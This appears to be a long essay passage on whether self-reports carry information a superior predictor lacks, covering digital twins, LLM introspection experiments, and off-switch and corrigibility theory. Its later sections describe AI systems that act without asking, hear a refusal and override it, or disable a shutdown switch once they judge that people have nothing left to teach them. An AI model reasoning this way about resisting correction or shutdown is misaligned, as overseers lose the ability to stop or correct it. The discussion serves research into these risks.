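In the best-known test of people against a machine, from 2015, Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell compared a computer's judgements of personality with those of people's friends and relatives. *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, which reused their predictions, describes the method. People filled in a standard personality questionnaire, and a regression was fitted to predict their scores from their Facebook likes. It then predicted the scores of people whose data had not been used to fit it. These predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at 0.56 on average, compared with 0.49 for the judgements of friends and relatives.

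The computer was more accurate than the friends, but it could not have been more accurate than the people themselves, because accuracy was measured against their own descriptions of themselves. The speed-dating experiment in the discussion of satisfaction also used self-reports as the standard. The computer's correlation of 0.56 left about two thirds of the variation in scores unexplained. *Toward Psychoinformatics* summarises an earlier study of more than 58,000 users, in which the correlations were only 0.29 to 0.43.

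Youyou and colleagues did include one comparison in which self-report could do worse. They tried to predict facts about people's lives, and for some of these, Facebook likes were more accurate than people's own questionnaire scores. But the questionnaire asked about traits such as being orderly or sociable, which is a roundabout way to learn whether someone smokes when the researchers could have asked them directly.

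### Building and scoring a digital twin

A digital twin is a language model told to respond to questions as a particular person would. It will answer almost any question, unlike a model that predicts only five personality scores from Likes. To build a twin, researchers interview the person at length or ask them hundreds of survey questions, then put the answers into the model's prompt. They test it by comparing its responses to new questions with the person's own answers, which they kept out of the prompt.

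Researchers usually divide the twin's accuracy by the person's own consistency, because it seems unfair to mark the twin down for missing answers that the person doesn't stick to. Suppose Ruth answers 100 yes-or-no questions and, when asked again two weeks later, gives the same answer to 80. Her twin matches 68 of her original answers. Its accuracy is 68 per cent, but its score against the retest benchmark is 68 ÷ 80, or 85 per cent.

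A good enough predictor could score above 100 per cent on this benchmark by forecasting a person's next answers better than her own previous answers do. Suppose Ruth has a settled answer to every question, gives it nine times in ten, and otherwise slips at random. Her two rounds will agree when she gives the settled answer both times (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or slips both times (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), which is 82 per cent of the time. A twin that always gave her settled answer would match 90 per cent of her answers in either round, so it would score 90 ÷ 82, or about 110 per cent.

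A program can also score high without any information about the person whose answers it predicts. If 66 of Ruth's original answers were the ones that most residents give, a program that always gave the most common answer would score 66 ÷ 80, or 82.5 per cent. Her twin's 85 per cent would be only 2.5 percentage points higher, which makes it look much less impressive.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) summarises the two best-known digital-twin projects. In 2024 Joon Sung Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people from interviews. Twins given both interview and survey data reproduced people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey, 86 per cent as consistently as people reproduced their own answers on retest. The Twin-2K-500 project, by Olivier Toubia and colleagues, collected more than 500 answers from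 each of 2,058 Americans. Its twins were 71.7 per cent accurate on average, or about 87.7 per cent of the retest benchmark, which implies that people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones with about 82 per cent accuracy.

### The person or the average person

Much of the work on twins in 2026 concerns how far scores like these reflect knowledge of the individual. Wang and colleagues explain the problem by imagining that someone shuffles the twins' answers at random among the people they represent. Ruth would get the answers from Martin's twin, and Martin would get somebody else's. The group average would stay the same, but the answers would no longer contain any information about particular people. A correct average therefore can't show that each twin resembles the person it represents.

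Wang and colleagues used the Twin-2K-500 data to reconstruct 12 behavioural studies. The digital twins could reproduce average effects, but were little help in predicting which people differed from the average. The researchers then tried a study of how supporters of each American party think the other side sees them, where knowing someone's party should make prediction easier. Newer models and fuller information improved some measures, but did not reliably reduce the number of real people researchers needed to ask.

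Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found a similar gap when they reran the Twin-2K-500 tests on other models, some of them much newer. Average accuracy across 17 tasks was between 67.8 and 72.0 per cent, close to the original result. But when they checked, for each question, whether people who gave higher answers had twins that gave higher answers, most correlations were below 0.30. In about half the tasks, the correlations were within the range that chance would produce.

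The twins did much better when Zhang and Ma checked, for each person, whether the twin's answers rose and fell from question to question as the person's did. This is an easier test, because nearly everyone agrees more strongly with "I try to be kind" than with "I enjoy starting quarrels". A model can get that pattern right using only general information about people.

Some of the twins' mistakes suggest that they were answering as a well-informed and sensible person would, which many of their owners had not done. When people estimate how many countries there are in Africa, their answers tend to move towards any number they have just heard, but the twins built on one model, Qwen 2.5 Max, gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95 per cent of cases. In a scenario about a risky vaccine, roughly 45 per cent of people typically refuse it, while Zhang and Ma report refusal rates of 0.2 to 9.4 per cent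 for five models. DeepSeek V4-Flash, one of the newer models, reproduced 11 of the 16 effects found in the human sample, compared with five to seven for the others, but came only fourth of the six in overall accuracy.

A digital twin based only on a person's writing does worse still. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models people's Facebook posts and had them answer a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them, and more posts did not steadily reduce the errors. For people with very high or very low scores, the models often predicted scores near the middle. The models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, which are now old.

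These results come from particular models and data, and a superior predictor could have far better ones. Zhang and Ma found that twins improved when the prompt contained facts relevant to the question, and the ruler has years of such facts about Ruth. Some of the low correlations may also reflect people's inconsistency, which no twin could predict. Still, anyone who says today that a model "knows" a person because it scores 87 per cent should first report how well the average person's answers would have scored as predictions.

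### The answer and the state behind it

Suppose the twins no longer had these problems. Every morning the town's health service asks Martin how he slept, and he says "fine". His twin predicts "fine" every time. It is 100 per cent accurate, and since Martin always gives the same answer, it also scores 100 per cent against the retest benchmark. But Martin has slept badly since his brother fell ill, and says "fine" because he doesn't want to discuss it.

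The twin predicted Martin's answer perfectly without any information about his sleep. Dividing the twin's accuracy by Martin's consistency cannot reveal this problem, because people can consistently give wrong or unforthcoming answers. Martin's own report is no more informative than the twin's prediction, so the ruler would not learn how he slept by asking him the usual question. It might learn by asking him differently, or from a sensor under his mattress. No comparable sensor exists for Ruth's headaches, because measures of pain depend on reports.

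An ideal experiment would determine a subject's state without asking, change that state, and check whether the subject's report changed too. This is hard to do with people but much easier with language models, because researchers can run the same model thousands of times, record the numbers inside it and alter them.

### Can a language model predict itself?

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) designed a test for privileged access that many later researchers have adapted. They trained a model to predict facts about its own reply to a given prompt, such as the reply's second character. They also trained a different model, the outsider, on the same records of the first model's behaviour and had it make the same predictions. They checked both models' predictions against the first model's actual replies.

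If a model can predict itself only from the record of its behaviour, an outsider with the same record should do about as well. In one comparison, the model predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, and the outsider 31.8 per cent. When Binder and colleagues changed a model's behaviour by training it further, its predictions changed to match. But the models failed to predict their own behaviour on tasks with long outputs, and they had no advantage over outsiders in predicting sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

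A model could have this advantage without observing itself. It might compute the beginning of its reply and take the second character from that, much as a person can find out how she would finish a proverb by starting to recite it. An outsider can't do quite the same thing, so this would still be a kind of privileged access, but it is very different from noticing a headache.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) raises another possibility, that a model may predict itself better than a second model does because the two differ in their training data and in what they learn easily. A third model that resembled the first closely enough might predict it just as well.

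Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) found evidence for both sides in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-8B, represents, and checked the descriptions against established methods for interpreting models from outside. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B scored 49.7 out of 100 on its own activity. A model of similar size from another company scored 21.1, and a much larger Llama model scored 12.6. But Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, scored 49.3. The larger model's score rose to 33.8 when the researchers first trained a component to translate Llama-3.1-8B's activity into the larger model's format, so the difference in format explained part of its low score.

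The advantage seems to belong to a type of model more than to one individual, as Nagel thought points of view do.

### Reporting an internal state

In some tests, a model reports a state instead of predicting a reply. One such test used temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters into a language model's choice of words. Some researchers counted a model as introspecting if it could write a sentence and then correctly say whether its temperature was high or low. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this is like taking a sleeping man's temperature, showing him the thermometer when he wakes, and asking whether he has a fever. He can answer correctly, but so could anyone else who read the thermometer.

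"Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI" proposes that a system introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. In the paper's experiments, four models judged whether their own sampling temperature was high or low. Models told to write a "crazy" sentence nearly always reported a high temperature, and models told to write a factual one nearly always reported a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Models were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and neither kind of judgement was more accurate than guessing.

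Temperature is a poor test, though, because it takes effect when software picks a word from the probabilities that the network has already produced. There may be nothing inside the network for the model to detect, just as people can't detect their blood group by introspection. The definition is more useful than the experiment, because it makes privileged access depend on how much effort it takes to find something out. Ruth can tell at once, without effort, that her head hurts. She would keep her privileged access if a ruler needed a scanner and months of calibration to find this out as reliably, but she would lose it if the ruler could do so as easily as she can.

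*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey 2026) comes closer to the ideal experiment. Lindsey recorded a model's activity as it read text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a control text, which left a pattern representing "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the model's activity while it was doing something else, in effect planting a thought, and asked whether the model noticed one. The best models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, detected and correctly named the planted concept about 20 per cent of the time, before it had affected anything they wrote. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable".

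Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles the choice-blindness studies. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into a model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model said the word was an accident, but if Lindsey had also planted the concept of bread in its earlier activity, it accepted the word as its own. The model apparently checked what it had been about to say, which people in the choice-blindness studies often seem not to have done. Planting the concept could therefore produce a false answer, because it changed what the model checked.

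Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such models are specifically detecting planted thoughts. In Lindsey's trials, something unusual happened only when someone had altered the model's activity, so the trials could not show which of the two the model was detecting. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt alone pushed a model strongly towards a concept and nobody altered its activity. Four openly available models often reported a planted thought in these trials, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two cases apart. Singh and colleagues could not run this check on the models Lindsey used. Their results suggest that a model may detect that something is unusual without identifying what it is.

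Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own internal activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input text predicted the labels just as well. When the researchers scrambled the labels so that they no longer matched anything in the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. The models could therefore have predicted the original labels from the text alone, without private access to their internal activity.

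### Knowing causes and habits

Models do worst on questions about why they behave as they do and how they usually behave. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied the causes of models' behaviour by editing prompts. One model misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables, so the original names had been misleading the model.

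Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their behaviour, using the measured result of each edit as the correct answer. The training worked well, so they repeated Binder's comparison with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training each on data about itself and on data about the other. In both cases, the other model predicted the effects of the edits as well as the model itself did. The models had learned from the experimental results, as Nisbett and Wilson would have expected of people, and had no advantage in predicting their own behaviour.

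In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured habits in 12 models, such as how often they abandoned a correct answer when a user disagreed. They then asked the models to predict their own rates in different situations. The correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04 when the models saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions. Three other predictors had higher correlations with a model's behaviour: its answers about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28), the average of what other models said about themselves (0.35), and the average measured behaviour of the other models (0.53).

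So the models mostly described AI assistants in general rather than themselves, just as digital twins often describe the average person. The models differed a great deal from one another on some of the tests, so they had individual traits to report. The one clear effect of naming the model in the question was to make its answers more flattering. Larger, more recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves. Training a model on its own record improved some predictions but also changed the behaviour being predicted, a difficulty similar to the one MacKay raised.

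Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's next reply depends on a computation it can carry out on the spot, while a habit shows up only across many situations and isn't contained in any single computation. This would also explain the conflict with Binder's results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, likewise treats privileged access as possible for certain tasks, but not as universal or reliable.

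### From models to people

The methods of these experiments apply to people better than the findings do. If Ruth predicts how she will react to the lamps, the ruler can also ask her how a typical resident would react. If her answer about the typical resident predicts her own behaviour equally well, her prediction about herself is no evidence of special self-knowledge. The ruler should also compare her predictions with those of an outsider who has all her records, preferably one who resembles her, such as a sister.

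The findings are also similar, since both people and models seem to report more accurately on what is happening in them now than on their habits or the causes of what they do. But it would be a mistake to treat the models' failures as evidence about human introspection. Models learn to talk about minds from text that people wrote, whereas a child learns to say "it hurts" while in pain. Blandfort and Pawar note that nothing in models' usual training rewards them for tracking their own tendencies. Lindsey also leaves open whether models have any experiences, so a model's failure to detect a planted concept is a poor guide to whether a person could fail to notice a severe pain.

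Researchers could run a human version of Binder's experiment by building a digital twin from everything Ruth has said and done, then having both her and the twin forecast choices she had yet to make. This would be a harder test than the one Morris and colleagues set, in which people had to beat only ordinary observers. Even if the twin won every round, that would show only that it predicted Ruth's choices better than she did. The researchers could not use the same method to score a contest over whether her head hurt, because the record of her choices does not contain the right answer.

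## What an objection adds when it could have been predicted

Ruth tells the ruler that her head hurts, but it predicted almost the same words weeks ago, so it seems to learn nothing from her. Information theory, the mathematical study of communication, gives an exact way to check this.

### Measuring what a report adds

The added information in a report is

I(S; R | M) = H(R | M) − H(R | S, M)

*S* is the person's state, such as whether Ruth has a headache tonight. *R* is her report, and *M* is everything the ruler already has, including her records, its sensor readings and its model of people like her. *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. The vertical bar means "given". So H(R | M) is how unsure the ruler is about what Ruth will say, and H(R | S, M) is how unsure it would be if it also knew her state. Subtracting the second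 from the first removes any surprise that has nothing to do with her state, such as whether she rounds her pain up to seven or down to six.

Suppose the ruler thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Ruth will have a headache tonight, and she reports correctly nine times in ten. H(R | M) is 1 bit and H(R | S, M) is 0.47 bits, so her report adds the difference, 0.53 bits. If the ruler was already 90 per cent sure of the headache, her report adds only about 0.21 bits. If the ruler knows for certain what she will say, both terms are zero and her report adds nothing. If he is 99 per cent sure what she will say, her report can add at most 0.08 bits on average, however accurately she can tell whether she has a headache.

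So a perfectly predicted objection gives the ruler no new information, but the ruler may still not know everything the objector knows. The information gained also equals H(S | M) − H(S | R, M), the ruler's uncertainty about the objector's state before she speaks minus its uncertainty afterwards. This difference is zero whenever the two uncertainties are equal, even if both are large. For example, Martin predictably said "fine" every morning, so the health service learned nothing from his answer about how he had slept.

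Added information is also an average over everything the person might say. If the ruler is 99 per cent sure that Ruth will complain and she does, it learns almost nothing. If she says that her evenings have been lovely, it learns that something is badly wrong with its forecast, which it can only find out by letting her speak.

### A worse judge who still adds information

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, devised a statistical test of whether human judges add anything to the data that a computer has. They applied it to emergency doctors' decisions about whether to admit 3,617 patients with acute bleeding in the gut. A standard risk score for such patients uses nine facts, such as pulse and blood pressure. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient later needed urgent treatment or died within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the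 patient survived and stayed out of hospital for that time.

A rule that admitted everyone with a score above 1 would have been right in 60 per cent of cases, compared with the doctors' 55, and would have caught 98 per cent of the serious cases, compared with their 99. Those figures alone might lead a hospital to replace the doctors with the score, but they don't show that the doctors were using information the score lacked. The researchers found this by pairing patients who were identical on all nine facts and swapping the doctors' decisions within each pair. If the doctors had known nothing beyond the nine facts, swapping should have helped about as often as it hurt. Among 1,000 pairs, it made the decisions worse in 42 and better in two. The doctors may, for example, have asked whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and are not part of the score.

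Nine facts are very few compared with years of records on every resident. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) describes a more demanding method. It sorts cases into groups that no model of a chosen kind can usefully divide, then checks whether human judgements still correlate with the outcome within a group. The method can handle free text, so the ruler could try it on letters of complaint. But both methods need a record of the outcome that doesn't come from the person making the judgement. The hospital had one, but the ruler has none for Ruth's headaches.

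### Evidence that the ruler already holds

If officials expected opposition and took it into account earlier, it should not change their minds now. Expecting opposition does not answer it, though officials who say "we expected some opposition" often seem to think it does.

Suppose the ruler starts with a 50 per cent probability that the lamps hurt Ruth. It thinks the chance that she will complain is 90 per cent if they do and 20 per cent if they don't. By Bayes' rule, a complaint should raise its probability to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82 per cent. In October the ruler finds a draft of her complaint on her computer and knows that she will send it in November. It should raise its probability to 82 per cent in October and keep it there when the letter arrives. If it stays at 50 per cent in October because she hasn't complained yet, and again in November because the complaint is no surprise,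 it has ignored the evidence.

The same holds if the ruler never saw a draft and predicted the complaint from her sensitivity to light and her bedtimes. It expected her to complain because it expected her head to hurt. Anyone can predict that a man who puts his hand in a flame will scream, but the scream is still good evidence of pain.

To set a foreseen objection aside, the ruler needs reason to think Ruth would make it even if it were false. Perhaps she has complained about every change in the town for ten years, including two that the ruler announced and never carried out. If she is 90 per cent likely to complain whether or not the lamps hurt her, her complaint leaves the probability that they do at 50 per cent. Most habitual complainers are less extreme. If her chance of complaining without being hurt is 60 per cent, the complaint still raises that probability to 60 per cent. The ruler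 still has to count her complaint, though it is weaker evidence than a calm neighbour's would be.

The ruler should count Ruth's objection only once, because ten copies of the same letter are not ten times the evidence. Her headaches count against the lamps, but the ruler also has to weigh the accidents the lamps prevent, so it may still be right to keep them.

### Letting Ruth accept or refuse

A ruler could weigh objections perfectly and still never let anybody stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that wants to do what is best for a person would let that person switch it off. In the town's version, leaving the other residents aside, the ruler can turn on Ruth's lamp, drop the plan, or propose it and let her accept or refuse. Dropping the plan is worth 0 to Ruth, and turning on the lamp is worth *U*, an amount she knows and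 the ruler does not.

If Ruth always decides correctly, she accepts when *U* is positive and refuses when it is negative. The ruler never does worse by asking her than by choosing for her, and it does better if it thinks either answer is possible. Even if it is very confident that the lamp will do her good, it can welcome a refusal, because a refusal would mean that the lamp was bad for her. This would not hold if the ruler regarded her refusals as random events, like a power cut.

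*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. It estimates that her benefit is between −40 and 60, with every value equally likely. If it books without asking, her expected benefit is the midpoint, 10. If it asks, there is a 60 per cent chance that she would benefit, by 30 on average, and she accepts. Otherwise she refuses and gets 0. Her expected benefit if it asks is therefore 0.6 × 30 = 18. The extra 8 comes from avoiding bookings that would harm her, which have a probability of 40 per cent and an average harm of 20.

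Suppose Alice gives the wrong answer with probability *e*. She gains the 18 only when she answers correctly, and she loses the 8 when she wrongly accepts, so asking is worth 18(1 − *e*) − 8*e*, or 18 − 26*e*. This is more than 10 as long as *e* is below 8/26, about 31 per cent, so the assistant should still ask her even if she is a rather poor judge of hotels.

Now suppose the assistant gets to know Alice better and narrows the range to between −5 and 25. The midpoint is still 10. A five in six chance of an average benefit of 12.5 contributes about 10.4, and a one in six chance of an average harm of 2.5 contributes about −0.4. Asking is now worth roughly 10.4 − 10.8*e*, so it is better than acting without asking only while *e* is below about 4 per cent. Because the assistant knows more about Alice, it has much less reason to risk her mistakes, even though her judgement is no worse than before.

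| Range of possible benefit | Acting | Asking, if she errs with probability *e* | Asking pays while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 − 26*e* | 31% |
| −5 to 25 | 10 | 10.4 − 10.8*e* | 4% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 − 41*e* | 1.2% |

The last row is Neth's example. In each row the limit on *e* is L/(G + L), where G is the expected gain from cases where acting helps and L is the expected loss from cases where it harms. As the ruler becomes more certain that its plan is good, L and the limit both shrink towards zero.

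A fixed error rate ignores the fact that people seldom make mistakes about things that matter a great deal to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a model in which a person accepts with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a worse judge. With β at 10, Alice would wrongly accept a harm of 40 about 2 per cent of the time, and a harm of 5 about 38 per cent of the time. Asking her is then worth about 16.5 in the wide range, compared with 10 for booking without asking. In the narrow range it is worth only about 8.4, so the assistant should still book without asking, because narrowing the range also removes the large harms that she was good at spotting.

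Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a machine should sometimes refuse to give people control. They say it would be irresponsible for a driverless car to show a toddler on the way to preschool a big red off switch. But the line between toddlers and competent adults depends partly on how much the machine knows, and a superior predictor might treat almost everyone like a toddler. Designers could make the machine ask more often by making it less certain than its evidence warrants. It would then serve people less well, and this loss would grow with the number of options it had.

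Asking also takes people's time. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a blog post on how easily the result breaks down, describes a hypothetical household robot that asks whether to switch itself off before it picks up each mug or touches a sofa cushion. Its owner would soon find it useless. In the narrow range above, asking is a mistake if the time it takes is worth more than about 0.4, even if Alice is never wrong.

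### Ruth's answer depends on what the ruler tells her

The original game assumes that the person knows everything relevant about the proposal. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game in which each side knows something that the other does not. A warehouse robot proposes to grab an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf bracket is failing, so the grab would be worth −840 to the supervisor. She can't see the bracket. She knows how much she minds a collapse, but she puts the chance of a hazard at only 30 per cent and values a safe grab at 430, so she expects a gain of 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. If the robot asked in the ordinary way, she would let it go ahead. The robot expects this, so it grabs the item without asking and brings down the stack.

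The failure disappears if she understands that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard. Ruth's consent would be equally uninformative if she accepted the lamps without knowing what the ruler knew about glare. The ruler shouldn't treat her "yes" as evidence that the lamps are good for her, all things considered, unless it has told her what it knows about glare.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that a machine may have good reason not to ask even a perfectly rational person before acting when each knows something the other does not. In their example, a user knows which version of an operating system she has, and her assistant knows which version its code is written for but cannot tell her. Running modern code on the old version crashes the computer, while running old code on the new version does little harm. If the assistant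 always asks, a user on the old version must always refuse, even when the code would have worked. The pair do best if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code, which raises their expected payoff from 1 to 1.75. Giving the user more information can make it best for the assistant to ask less often.

### Listening without giving way

Neth's main argument is that making a machine uncertain about what people want does not guarantee that it will let them stop it. In the example with a range from −10 to 90, suppose that Alice errs 2 per cent of the time. Booking the hotel is worth 40, while giving her the final say is worth about 39.7. The assistant could also hear her answer and then decide for itself. If she refuses, it should infer that she probably would not like the hotel, and its estimate of her benefit drops from 40 to about 2.8. That is still above 0, so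 it books anyway.

The assistant learned a great deal from Alice's refusal but acted as it would have anyway. Even a large fall in the ruler's uncertainty may leave its best option unchanged. Ruth could therefore be right both that the ruler learned from her and that asking her made no difference to its decision. Neth calls an incentive to listen to people and then perhaps ignore them "cold comfort".

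A machine might even choose not to hear the objection. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never makes a decision-maker foreseeably worse off, but Neth points out that the proof assumes someone who maximises expected benefit and is certain to revise their beliefs correctly. A cautious system that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid evidence that could mislead it. Exact revision by the rules of probability also takes too much computation in complicated cases, so a realistic system should allow for the possibility that it will revise its beliefs badly.

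Neth accepts that ignoring Alice in these circumstances looks reasonable if the assistant started with reasonable beliefs, since her refusal is probably a mistake or too unimportant to matter. It looks much worse if the assistant started with strange beliefs and is planning something irreversible, such as a cure for climate change that turns the sky orange for ever. Making the machine uncertain about what people want was supposed to spare designers from having to get its initial beliefs exactly right. But if people can err, the outcome depends on those beliefs again.

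### When the ruler has nothing left to learn

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention an important limitation of their model, which is that the person's decision is the machine's only source of information about what she wants. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed from them, and then act. Garber and colleagues prove a related result. They call a person's observations redundant if, given what the machine has observed, they reveal nothing more about the situation. When her observations are redundant, there is a best policy in which the machine never asks her.

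Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops this into a general argument. Applied to the town, it runs:

1. The ruler lets Ruth stop it because her decisions contain information about what is good for her.
2. It could get the same information by watching and questioning her, without giving her any power to stop it.
3. Once it has learned all it can, her decisions tell it nothing more.
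4. From then on it can only lose by giving way to her, since she is sometimes wrong.
5. A ruler that foresees this has a reason to stop her from switching it off now, so that it will still be there to act later.

Some uncertainty may remain that no observation could resolve. Arbital argues that this won't help Ruth, because the ruler would choose whatever was best on average across the remaining possibilities. The ruler would also resist anyone who tried to change the assumptions it had learned from, since, judged by its current assumptions, the new ones would lead it to do the wrong thing.

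Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) turns the argument into a comic sketch. An AI that has badly misunderstood its instructions plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. People try to switch it off, pointing out that they know the colour and it still doesn't. It asks them, they say red, and it goes ahead with red paperclips.

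The sketch also suggests the best reply, which is that the AI goes wrong because it could never have learned that people don't want paperclips, not because it stopped deferring after learning everything it could. A ruler that began with sound assumptions and took in all the evidence would be right about what was good for Ruth, or as nearly right as anyone could be, so she would lose little if it stopped asking her. On this view, full updating is dangerous only when the starting assumptions are wrong.

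Russell made much the same point to Eliezer Yudkowsky in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published. He said the AI in the example could be certain of something so bad only if somebody had given every other possibility a probability of zero. If its idea of human wishes were slightly off, so that people got 99.9 per cent of the possible benefit, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence no longer seems worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. He also thinks any learning rule people now know how to write down would settle on something very far from what they value. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the two disagree mainly about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

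The reply is correct as far as it goes. If the ruler's assumptions are sound and the learning is complete, Ruth's objection has no further use as information. But residents cannot tell from the ruler's confidence whether its assumptions are sound.

### A wrong assumption seen from inside

Bayes' rule multiplies the starting probability of a hypothesis by how well the hypothesis fits the evidence. If the starting probability is zero, the result is zero whatever the evidence. Suppose the designers allowed that residents might care about safety, comfort and money, but never considered the night sky. When Ruth says she misses the stars, the ruler has to explain her words with something on its list. It may decide that "stars" is her way of talking about her headaches. Further evidence will only help it choose among the explanations on its list, which doesn't include the right one.

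*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a case where protest is useless. A machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person wants. A programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the machine values the bad outcome at 54. It therefore rates the risky action higher whatever the person wants. Her instructions may change its estimate of what she wants, but no estimate would make it choose the safe action. Adding a shutdown button does not help if the machine decides for itself whether to obey. Carey finds that a hard-wired shutdown does help, unless the machine can avoid situations where somebody could use it.

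Errors can also be subtler. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) concerns systems that infer what people want from what they do. It proves that such a system has no guarantee of learning exactly the right goals if it is wrong about how actions lead to results or how much people discount the future. Suppose the ruler wrongly believes that a footpath runs from Ruth's street to a dark field. When she never walks there, it will take this as evidence that she doesn't care about the stars. The theorem is about learning goals exactly, and a slightly wrong assumption will presumably lead to slightly wrong goals, but imagining a path that doesn't exist is a larger mistake.

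A machine can sometimes detect that its assumptions are wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) first proves that a robot with a correct model does better by inferring what a fallible person wants than by following every order. In its simulations of incorrect models, robots whose models leave out things the person cares about disobey too often, and can do worse than robots that always obey. If the model instead includes everything relevant plus some irrelevant things, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys. The paper proposes that a robot obey the first ten orders and check, for each one separately, whether any wishes its model allows for would make that order the best choice. If it often finds none, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying.

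That is a good safeguard for a ruler that finds people baffling. Carey warns that a system protected against some kinds of wrong assumption remains exposed to the others. A superior predictor is especially exposed to those that don't spoil its forecasts of people's words and actions, because these mistakes may not show up as surprises. Suppose it assumes that complaints about change are a habit that wears off, and correctly predicts that Ruth will complain in November and fall silent by April. She may have fallen silent because she feels better or because she has given up. The ruler takes her silence for contentment, and each correct forecast makes it more confident. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) illustrates a related limit with a machine that learns someone's taste in risotto from her choices between recipes. However many choices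 it sees, it can learn only the order in which she ranks the recipes, not how much she prefers one to another. A ruler that has to weigh Ruth's evenings against other people's accidents needs to know how strong the preferences are, as well as their order.

The formula for added information does not protect against the ruler's mistaken assumptions, because the ruler has to calculate it from its own probabilities. If it believes that complaints are mere habit, it will calculate that Ruth's complaint adds nothing, while someone with better assumptions would get a different answer from the same records. Her objection may also inform the designers or her neighbours, who do not have the ruler's data. A letter that the ruler had predicted might be their first sign that it has misunderstood what lamps are for.

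### Objections that nobody asked for

Even a ruler with sound assumptions has reason to keep listening to the people it governs, because they change and its knowledge of them goes out of date. Suppose that on any given day there is a 5 per cent chance that Ruth's headaches will start or stop. If the ruler is certain today that she has them, then without further evidence it can be only 74 per cent sure in a week and 52 per cent sure in a month, which is barely better than chance. A ruler that also tracks her sleep and her purchases of painkillers would lose track more slowly. Her report adds most when the change has left no trace in anything else the ruler records.

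Some situations are new to everyone, such as the first winter under white lamps or, perhaps, the first time a resident combines the lamps with a new migraine drug. The ruler has no earlier reports from people in exactly that position, so it has to forecast from similar cases. It should be less certain of these forecasts, and if it has judged its own uncertainty correctly, it will know when to ask. An unprompted objection is most useful when the ruler did not realise that the situation was new.

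The ruler's model learned from old reports, and the meaning of reports can change. If residents find that letters of complaint have no effect, they will write fewer of them, and a model that learned to treat few letters as a sign of satisfaction will become less and less accurate. The ruler can also spoil its own evidence. If it dims the lamps of everyone it expects to complain, it will never find out which of them would have complained otherwise. And if it stops collecting reports because its forecasts have been so good, it will have no way to discover when they no longer are.

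The ruler could deal with much of this by questioning a random sample of residents every month. A sample represents the town better than letters do, because people who write tend to be angrier or have more time. But a questionnaire covers only what its author thought to ask, and the town's questionnaire had no question about the stars. If forty people on one street write separately to say that the new lamps hum, the ruler should still send somebody to listen, even though those people may not be typical.

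## First-person authority that does not depend on knowing better

Suppose the ruler is right more often than Ruth about her headaches, her evenings and what she cares about, and has nothing left to learn from her. If people defer to what she says about herself only because she is the best source, they should defer to the ruler instead.

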